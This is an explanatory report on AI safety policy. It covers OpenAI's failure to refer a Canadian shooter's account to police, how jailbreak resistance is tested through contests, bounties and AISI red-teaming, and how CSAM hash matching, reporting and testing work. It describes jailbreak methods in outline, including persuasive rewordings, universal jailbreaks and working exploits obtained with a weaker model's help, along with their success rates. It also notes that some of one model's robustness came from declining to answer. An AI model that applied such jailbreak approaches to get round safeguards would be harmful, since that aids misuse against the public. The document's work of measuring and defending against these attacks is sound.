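Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary then wrote in her letter of 26 February that a user might pose an imminent risk without revealing a target, method or time in a conversation, so OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June.

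OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. It said it would direct people in distress to local helplines.

O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months ago", which may mean that it began before the attack. Global News asked the company for the exact date. If the criteria changed before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and perhaps referred this one in time. A company that lowers its threshold needs to review recent cases as well as new ones. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. By September his office said that the company had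 reviewed past cases, but that it was too early to call its measures sufficient.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia then sued OpenAI in California over its failure to alert the police. The courts have not yet decided whether the company was legally responsible.

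### How lawmakers responded

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Federal ministers were more cautious. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reported that in April Solomon warned that "hard cases make bad laws", and that Marc Miller, the culture minister, called the failure "fundamentally a human error".

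The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. According to *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026), companies would have to publish the criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to notify the police, and disclose how many notifications they made and in what circumstances. The bill would not require companies to report threats, but a later review would consider whether to make notification compulsory.

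If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill would also require the chatbot to stop the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. This could help someone who is still undecided, but it would not warn a potential victim. The highest administrative penalty would be C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

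CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported that on 19 November a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on the bill. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that companies and their staff could be held accountable for what an AI system does.

### Whether companies should refer more cases

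The argument for more referrals is that police can combine a warning with information the company lacks. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns. An ambiguous conversation might have looked much more serious to officers who knew about those visits. A ban alone also stops the company from seeing what a worrying user does, without reducing the danger that user poses. Still, a referral might not have prevented the attack, since police might have found no grounds to act.

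Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that a duty to report would threaten privacy by encouraging companies to watch their users more closely. The reasoning for such a duty could also apply to email and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write. A low threshold for reporting could also expose innocent users to police investigations.

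OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read some of them, so users whose conversations were read have already lost some privacy. Geist's argument still applies to everyone else, because a company facing penalties for missed threats would have reason to scan and keep more. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that even Bill C-34, with its unclear duties and large fines, would push companies towards telling the police more.

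The other difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A strict rule identifies 50 of them and wrongly refers one harmless user in 100,000, or about 1,000 people. A looser rule identifies 80 and wrongly refers one in 10,000, or about 10,000 people.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 50 | 80 |
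| Harmless users referred | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | about 5% | about 0.8% |

The looser rule finds 30 more attackers but produces about 9,000 more false referrals, or 300 for each additional attacker. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on what the police do next. Checking 300 names against existing records to find one attacker seems reasonable, but sending armed officers to 300 homes does not. A lower threshold is therefore easier to justify if a trained police unit first compares each referral with what it already knows. The direct contact that OpenAI promised could make this possible.

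Someone still has to set the threshold for reporting a conversation. Laidlaw, an expert quoted in The Logic, supports regulating AI platforms but thinks the government would have to define any reporting threshold very narrowly. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) objects to reporting every disturbing conversation, because that would overwhelm the police, and also to a private threshold that outsiders cannot examine.

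Publishing the criteria, as Bill C-34 proposes, is a sensible start because it needs no extra surveillance. But a count of notifications would leave out cases a company considered reporting but did not, including the one in June 2025. A regulator would learn more from a sample of those cases, together with police figures on how many referrals proved useful.

### Whether one team can review every harm

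One team can reasonably run the review queue, keep the case records and carry out bans for every type of harm, because separate teams would each see only part of an operation like that of the resellers described earlier. But the same people should not read every kind of case.

The clearest reason is that different harms require different expertise. Someone who can recognise stolen passwords may not know whether a question about a virus is routine, and a biologist may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a teenager's threat is serious. OpenAI brought in behavioural experts, which suggests that its general reviewers also needed help with cases involving violence.

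Reviewers may be unable to judge some cases of espionage or weapons development without classified information, which a government can share only with people who hold a security clearance. A company also has a reason to restrict which staff can read detailed answers about weapons, because every reviewer who reads one learns something dangerous.

Viewing abuse images and graphic violence can harm reviewers. A shared pool of reviewers would show this material to people who could otherwise work on fraud or malware. A small specialist group limits how many people see it, but each member sees far more, so members need rotation and psychological support.

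The best arrangement is therefore a shared intake team that passes serious cases to specialists. For rare harms, some of the specialists can be outside experts on call. The main risk is that a generalist dismisses a case that a specialist would have recognised as dangerous. Specialists can reduce this risk by regularly checking a sample of the dismissed cases.

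## Testing safeguards against jailbreaks

A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards off, while a safeguard test measures how much work it takes to get the same help from the protected product. Davies reported only a weak link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates AI models. Models' scores on capability benchmarks accounted for about a tenth of the variation in their resistance.

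Testers have to choose tasks that the model could complete without safeguards, because otherwise an attack may fail only because the model lacks the skill. For its cyber tests of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic therefore picked tasks that two of its older models could usually finish, so a failed attack was probably due to a refusal or a block.

### What the tests measure

| Kind of test | Main measurement | Main weakness |
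|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | Share of attempts or tasks that succeed | Often relies on attacks that someone has already described |
| Expert red team | Working time to the first break | Depends heavily on the skill of a few people |
| Bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks | Successes in the total hours or attempts | Mixes people of very different skill, and the hours are estimates |
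| Government testers | Time to a break and how far it extends | Often have little time before a release |

Testers also record how broadly a jailbreak works, but they define "universal" in different ways. AISI uses the word for techniques that work across a range of harm categories, while Anthropic's cyber tests use it for techniques that unlock most or all cyber tasks. In a bounty, it usually means one technique that gets answers to a fixed list of questions, so a longer list makes the standard harder to meet. If a technique has an 80 per cent chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it will work on all five questions in a list about 33 per cent of the time, and on all ten in a longer list about 11 per cent of the time.

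The quality of a model's answers also matters, because a vague or wrong answer gives an attacker little help. In a public demonstration in 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards and look for shared details. This grader refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and Anthropic later estimated that 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have received a different result on a second run.

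Graders can disagree much more than that. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had models from five companies judge the same apparent jailbreaks. The share judged harmful ranged from 20 to 67 per cent, depending on the judge. Readers therefore need to know the grading rule to interpret a success rate.

### The contests of 2025

Anthropic's first large exercise was a 3,000-hour test of its prototype classifiers. Over two months, 183 outside participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that produced detailed answers to all ten, but nobody won the full prize.

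In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, which Anthropic estimates took about 3,700 hours. Four participants cleared all eight questions, but none did so in the first five days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

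The demonstration was easier to beat than a live product. Attackers learned immediately from the automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon maker would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In production, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness.

People also attacked the 2026 successor, and Cunningham and colleagues counted only one serious jailbreak. The new system is probably more robust than separate input and output classifiers, but one jailbreak is very little evidence. The new system's true jailbreak rate could plausibly be as high as 0.024 per 1,000 attempts, while the older design's could be as low as 0.011.

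### The tests before Claude Fable 5

Much of the testing for Fable 5 covered long cyber tasks, such as creating ransomware or taking over a test system. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not expect them to be unbreakable.

Anthropic ran a bug bounty with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests. By 5 June 2026, the public part had received about 100,000 attempts, representing roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were simpler ones with more legitimate uses.

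However, the public participants attacked Opus 4.8, an earlier model with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. The text classifier was the same, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus. In a smaller private contest on Fable 5, participants made 2,000 submissions without success. Participants also could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, so they had fewer options than a determined attacker would.

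Anthropic's automated attacker could go back after a block and had up to 400 turns for each task. It completed 5 per cent of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This is strong evidence of improvement because Anthropic tested all three models with the same attacker.

AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

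Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful cyber requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Testing known jailbreaks helps catch old weaknesses, but AISI's result suggests that it is a poor guide to whether safeguards would stop an expert who develops a new jailbreak.

Private firms, which mostly tested the protected version of Opus 4.8, had mixed results. Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in Firefox with a method that took five days to adapt to the launch safeguards, but the method was not universal. 10a Labs failed to get the model to create ransomware after trying for about 20 hours. These results roughly fit Anthropic's expectation of several days' work, at least for individual tasks.

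### The results for Fable 5.1

Anthropic repeated much of this testing for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It revised the automated attacker's tasks and retested the older models on them to keep the comparison fair. Software checked whether the attacker had achieved a concrete result, such as encrypting a victim's files. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. It did report 11 possible breaks, and these show how hard it can be to define success:

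- In one, Fable 5.1 had found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows.
- In six, the testers obtained material that the policy allows but did not end up with a working exploit.
- In four, they did produce a working exploit, but only with the help of a weaker model.

Anthropic attributes the critical steps in those four cases to the weaker model and expects that such models could do about as well unaided. That is plausible, but Anthropic does not report testing the weaker model on the same tasks without Fable 5.1, so it is unclear how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

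Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects. It got useful answers on two of the dual-use subjects and none of the harmful ones. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it had no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level of its severity scale.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

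OpenAI has focused its bounties on universal jailbreaks in biology. The first, described in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. For GPT-5, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts could win $10,000.

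In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the list to five questions. As the earlier calculation shows, a shorter list can be much easier to clear, so even if an attempt succeeded against GPT-5.5 and another failed against GPT-5, GPT-5.5's safeguards would not necessarily be weaker. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the prize to $50,000.

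Participants in the GPT-5.5 programme had to keep their prompts, the model's answers and all findings confidential. OpenAI has good reason to hide a working biological jailbreak, but it could publish the number of participants, hours and successes without revealing any method. The size of the prize alone is very little evidence of how well the safeguards work.

### What no successes in 1,000 hours can show

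If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n hours without a success, the true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 1,000 hours, that is about one universal jailbreak every 330 hours. Twenty people working eight hours a day would reach 330 hours in about two days.

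| Exercise | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest plausible rate per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, 2025 | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Public demonstration, 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Public bounty before Fable 5, 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1, 2026 | 74 | 0 | about 40 |

The public demonstration ended with a universal jailbreak and the bounty before Fable 5 did not, but the demonstration sets a lower upper limit on the jailbreak rate. A test that finds no universal jailbreak can therefore be weaker evidence of safety than a longer test that finds one. The comparison does not show that the 2025 system was safer, because the questions, tasks and models were different.

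The private contest on Fable 5 provides even weaker evidence, because no successes in 2,000 submissions is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5 per 1,000. For the 100,000 attempts on the protected Opus 4.8, the upper limit is 50 times lower, at 0.03 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts.

Even these limits are too simple, because they give every hour of testing equal weight. An AISI specialist may achieve more in an afternoon than a hobbyist does in a month, and a hundred people who try the same well-known trick have tested only one idea. The success rate can also change over time. In the public demonstration, all four participants who cleared every question did so in the last two days, probably because they had learned from earlier failures. A real attacker can keep trying long after a contest ends.

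Once someone publishes or sells a universal jailbreak, others can use it without any skill of their own. How soon the first person finds one and how quickly the company notices and fixes it therefore matter more than the average attacker's chance of success.

### How far robustness carries over between harms

In AISI's tests, strong protection against one harm has not guaranteed strong protection against others. Davies says the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. AISI reports that the time needed to find a biological jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, but it still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

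AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to the resources companies put into "building, testing, and deploying strong defences", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This helps to explain why safeguards are more robust for some harms than for others, since companies have built special classifiers for biology but not for every harm in their usage policies.

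Franco makes a broader comparison, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Automated attackers tried to get three Claude models to fulfil the requests, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five judges considered the answer harmful. The table combines the two attack methods used against all three models and shows six of the ten categories.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
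|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social, such as hate speech | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Information and political | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, successful attacks almost disappeared in cybersecurity but only halved in child safety. Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity and none specifically for child safety, so we would expect this difference if classifiers mostly protect the category they cover. But privacy also improved a great deal without a new classifier, so the model's training must have contributed too.

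Fable 5.1 did much worse than Fable 5 on crime and hate speech but stayed strong on cybersecurity. Most of the rise in successful attacks in the criminal and economic category came from requests that the attacker had reworded once to sound more persuasive. These succeeded 160 times out of 1,017 on Fable 5.1, compared with five times on Fable 5. Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more willing to accept a framing that made a harmful request look legitimate. This seems to be a general weakness, and the cyber safeguards may have hidden it in the cybersecurity results.

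In the child safety tests, single persuasive rewordings succeeded once in 747 attempts on Fable 5 and 34 times on Fable 5.1. Attacks that searched through many rewordings succeeded 41 times on Fable 5.1, down from 76 on Fable 5. The overall result for a category can therefore look stable while one defence improves and another deteriorates.

The study has serious limitations. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. Fable 5 gave no answer in 44 per cent of attempts, so some of its apparent robustness comes from declining to respond. No one checked the judges' decisions by hand on a large scale, and the study did not reproduce all the filters and monitoring of a live product. It also had no separate category for biological or chemical weapons, where Anthropic has used special classifiers the longest.

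Anthropic's tests show that some protection carries over from one type of harm to another. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 100 per cent with the one Anthropic uses on its website. Across all subjects, the same system prompt raised the share of harmless answers to single harmful requests from 94.7 to 99.5 per cent. Cyber classifiers also reduced the technical help the model gave with building systems to produce or distribute child abuse content, because both kinds of misuse involved writing software.

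Other weaknesses were limited to one subject. Questions about illegal drugs, for example, accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on single harmful requests without the system prompt. Anthropic warns against comparing its scores for long conversations across categories because it grades each category by different rules. An 84 per cent score for child safety, for example, does not mean the model is weaker there than in a category where it scores 90 per cent.

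A company can test whether a weakness is general by repeating a successful attack with requests about other harms. If the attack works on most of them, the cause is probably something shared, such as the model's training or the software around the classifiers. One example is the programming error that let some text through after a flag, which engineers could fix once for every harm. If the attack works on only one harm, the classifier for that harm probably has a gap in its rules or examples, and fixing the gap will do little for the others.

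### From test results to a claim about risk

A finding such as "two days to a partial break" does not tell a company whether it can release a model. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for reaching that decision:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what the company is assuming.
2. List the planned safeguards. They should include measures that prevent harmful answers, measures that keep attackers off the service, and measures that keep both working over time.
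3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders produce or check some of it.
4. Plan regular new tests, because attackers will develop new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down the reasons, and ideally show them to outsiders.

OpenAI has a similar process. Its Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires a Safeguards Report that lists each route to severe harm, the safeguards against it, and how well those safeguards work. An internal group then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

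The written justification in the fifth step can be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from those that rely on safeguards. Once a model has the dangerous ability, developers can use only the second kind, and its strength is limited by the quality of the safeguard tests that support it.

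Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a company could turn testers' hours into an estimate of harm. Their model rests on the idea that safeguards cost attackers time and that many attackers will give up. The expected harm per year is:

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of succeeding after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. Safeguards add to the time an attacker needs, and red-teaming provides an estimate of the increase. The company then subtracts the harm it would expect if the model did not exist.

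Suppose that 100 novices try to make a weapon each year and each needs answers to 200 questions. With an unprotected model, they can ask ten questions a week and finish in 20 weeks, after which each has a 10 per cent chance of success. If 30 of them would continue for that long, the expected number of successes is three. Now suppose that getting past the safeguards takes 1.5 working days per question. This adds 60 weeks, and if only two people would continue for 80 weeks, the expected number of successes falls to 0.2. But if someone spends a week finding a universal jailbreak, which works on every question, the project takes only 21 weeks and the safeguards provide almost no protection.

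Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because constant bans would leave red-teamers little time to look for jailbreaks. The company tells the red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks.

Testing continues after release, and the company promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk approaches its limit. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. That result depends on the figures chosen for the simulation, and a company whose attackers needed only a few days would have to respond much faster.

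The least reliable inputs are those that red teams cannot measure. Experts have to estimate how many people will attempt misuse, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A company that chooses cautious values for all of them may restrict an AI model that is safe. The risk model also assumes that attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that AI affects the risk only by saving time.

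The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so the company must first show that its model adds no serious risk through anyone else. Anthropic could not easily show this for Mythos 5, because it believes that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These attackers can hire people to look for jailbreaks full-time, so a delay that would discourage a novice might only increase their costs.

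The method works best for harms that require an attacker to get many answers over weeks or months, such as a biological weapon or a long intrusion. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply when a few requests can do significant harm. With child sexual abuse material, for instance, a company cannot rely on the offender giving up halfway or on repairing its safeguards within a month.

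## Child sexual abuse material: matching, mandatory reporting and limits on testing

Much of the defence against child sexual exploitation comes from the safeguards shared with other harms. Text classifiers screen for sexual role-play about minors and for grooming messages, much as other classifiers screen for malware, and banned users can appeal through the same process as users banned for spam. Images need their own tools and rules. A company can compare an uploaded picture with a list of known abuse images, and US law requires it to report what it finds. Criminal law also limits how the company can test an image generator.

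### How hash matching works

An ordinary hash, such as programmers use to check a downloaded file, changes completely if a single pixel changes. An offender could defeat it by saving the picture again at a slightly lower quality. Companies therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same. A simple version has four steps:

1. Software shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, which removes colour and fine detail.
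2. It compares each square with the one to its right and writes 1 if the right-hand square is brighter and 0 if it is not. This gives a fingerprint of 64 digits.
3. It compares the fingerprint with every fingerprint in a database of known material and counts the digits that differ.
4. If the number of differences is within a set tolerance, it reports a match.

Resizing or compressing the picture changes only a few digits, so it still matches. Mirroring or heavily cropping it changes many more and may prevent a match in this simple version.

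A higher tolerance catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Suppose that the database holds 12.1 million fingerprints and that the digits of a harmless picture are as random as coin tosses:

| Digits allowed to differ | Chance that a harmless picture matches | False matches among a billion harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 1.5 trillion | almost certainly none |
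| 4 | about 1 in 2.2 million | about 450 |
| 8 | about 1 in 300 | about 3.4 million |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 | about 114 million |

Longer fingerprints make chance matches much rarer, but the fingerprints of real pictures resemble each other more than random ones do. The table still shows how quickly false matches can overwhelm a system that scans billions of files if the tolerance is loose.

The database size in this example comes from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them. NCMEC analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list, so a close match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score.

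Matching works well because offenders share the same files for years. Images of one child have circulated for two decades and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in material sent to NCMEC. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025, only 48 per cent were unique. Matching also spares analysts from viewing the same abuse repeatedly and leaves them more time for new images, which may show a child who is still in danger.

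### Why new images escape

Newly generated images and new photographs of real abuse have no fingerprint in any database. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes a scan that can check a traveller's phone against a police database of millions of files in about 15 seconds. The scan cannot detect material that the police have never seen.

Generative models make this gap much larger. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of guidelines from a child-protection organisation that also builds detection tools, describes offenders who fine-tune widely shared models on existing abuse images. The models then produce images of the same child in new poses and acts, and these won't match the old images even though the victim is known.

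The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, identified 6,310 photorealistic AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026. That was 40 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to Infobae's *Las denuncias por material de abuso sexual infantil generado con IA* (2026). The number of AI-generated videos grew even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. These figures count only what the IWF's analysts found, so the true totals must be higher.

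Image classifiers can flag some of the new images that matching misses, because they estimate whether a picture shows a child and whether it is sexual. But they can mistake a young-looking adult for a child, or a family's beach photograph for abuse. They are also hard to build, because developers cannot simply collect training examples that are illegal to possess. A person should therefore check a classifier's flag before the company reports a user.

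Anthropic uses both methods to check uploads on its own services. It reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure does not show how many users were involved or how many of the images were new.

### The duty to report and the data it requires

US companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of it. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. It also requires companies to preserve reported material for one year, up from 90 days, which gives police more time to seek the evidence.

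Companies must report only the CSAM they become aware of, and using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. A company that does not look for CSAM will have less to report. Just over 300 companies submitted reports in 2025, although more than 2,000 had registered to do so. A low number of reports from an AI company could mean that few of its users upload abuse images or that the company rarely checks.

NCMEC adds its own analysis to each report and makes it available to the police. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated more than 53,000 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. But over 10 per cent of the reports from companies had too little information to show where the offence took place. Some companies, including three AI companies (Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI), gave too little information to show this in more than half their reports. NCMEC says X.AI's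 reports improved significantly in early 2026.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, recommends that reports include the image, the prompt, account details and the order of events. It also suggests grouping reports by user or incident. For example, if a user uploads 50 files in an evening, the police would get one report showing the whole pattern instead of 50 separate ones.

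The legal duty to report is also OpenAI's stated reason for making an exception to zero data retention. OpenAI scans images and files for CSAM when a customer submits them. If the classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even if it stores none of the customer's other content.

OpenAI could hardly make a useful report about an image it had already deleted, and without a human check it would send NCMEC the classifier's mistakes. But if a hospital, for instance, used OpenAI's models to analyse clinical photographs of children, a harmless image could be kept and viewed by a stranger. The exception also covers only the image. OpenAI does not mention keeping the accompanying prompt, although its own proposals recommend including it in a report where available.

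### What the figures on AI-related reports count

In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline said AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image.

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form. Some companies tick it when a user generates an abuse image, and others when a user only asks for one or uploads a known image with a prompt. Amazon ticked it when it found possible matches with known abuse images in data it was collecting to train its models.

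Most of those matches were also wrong. In January 2026, an Amazon spokesperson said the company had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). People later reviewed the year's 1,098,047 reports about training data, and Amazon found that only 4,376 (0.4 per cent) were CSAM and retracted the rest. Amazon had scanned billions of files, so even a low rate of false matches produced more than a million reports.

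NCMEC could not have found the errors itself, because Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor its hash. Pfefferkorn also blames the design of the form and asks why it took journalists to discover what the reports meant. NCMEC told her it was modernising its reporting system over several years, but that any form would depend on what companies chose to enter.

NCMEC first counted 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page now gives a figure of more than 400,000, which is roughly what remains without Amazon's reports. It breaks them down as follows:

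| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| An attempt to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Abuse material that a company found in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
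| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 200,000+ |

About half of the reports do not show how anyone used AI, and fewer than 2 per cent clearly involve a user who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. In November 2026 the research institute Childlight nevertheless highlighted a rise of more than 8,400 per cent since 2023. The arithmetic is correct, but the rise is in reports that mention AI. According to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026), Childlight's researchers cautioned that changes in detection and reporting may have contributed.

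The same reports can also understate the problem. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had labelled only about 11,000. OpenAI proposes that companies mark each file as confirmed or very likely AI-generated, suspected, or unknown. This would help investigators decide whether they are looking for a real child, but only if companies can distinguish AI-generated files from real ones and make the effort to do so.

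### Safety by Design

Amazon scanned its training data as part of a voluntary commitment it made in April 2024. The commitment is based on the Safety by Design principles, which Thorn and All Tech Is Human, an organisation that works on responsible technology, drew up with companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face. The principles cover a model's development, deployment and maintenance.

The first principle is to keep abuse material out of the training data and report any that the developer confirms. Amazon, however, sent its reports first and had people review them later. If it had reviewed them first, NCMEC would have received 4,376 reports instead of more than a million.

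Removing abuse images from the training data is not enough, because a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine the two to produce abuse images. Thorn therefore advises developers to address the risk of having both kinds of image in the same training data. For example, a developer could leave out the pornography, since many more customers have a legitimate need for pictures of children. This is harder to bypass than a filter, but someone with a copy of the model may be able to undo it by fine-tuning.

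Other measures apply after training. Amazon blocks exploitative prompts and puts an invisible watermark in every picture its own image models produce. By identifying a picture as AI-generated, the watermark can save police from searching for a victim who does not exist, though it does not prevent abuse.

### Why testers cannot use ordinary red-teaming

The principles also call for repeatedly stress-testing what a model can produce, but a tester who gets an image model to produce CSAM may have committed a crime.

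The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to serious legal risk. As a result, developers could not see when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) noted that testers could commit an offence even if they created an illegal image by accident.

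Companies can use three main substitutes:

- **Testing the components separately.** Testers check whether the model can produce adult sexual images and, in a separate session, ordinary pictures of children. If it can do both, they should assume that it can combine them. If it cannot produce sexual images at all, the risk is much lower. This test reveals a dangerous ability but not whether the safeguards would stop someone from using it.
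- **Testing the filter without the generator.** Testers send forbidden requests to the input classifier while the image model is disconnected, so no picture can result. They learn which requests get through, but not what the model would have drawn.
- **Testing with text only.** Testers give a chat model written scenarios and assess its replies. Thorn's definition of CSAM covers only images and video, so written tests carry less legal risk, though some jurisdictions also restrict sexual writing about children.

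Anthropic's child safety evaluations of Fable 5.1, such as the long conversations described earlier, are text-only. Claude writes text and does not generate photographs, so these tests cover much of what a user could get from it directly. For a company that offers an image generator, a good result on written conversations would provide very little evidence about the safety of the images.

### Legal permission to test

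The UK has created a way to permit real tests. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a minister can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against a list of offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF.

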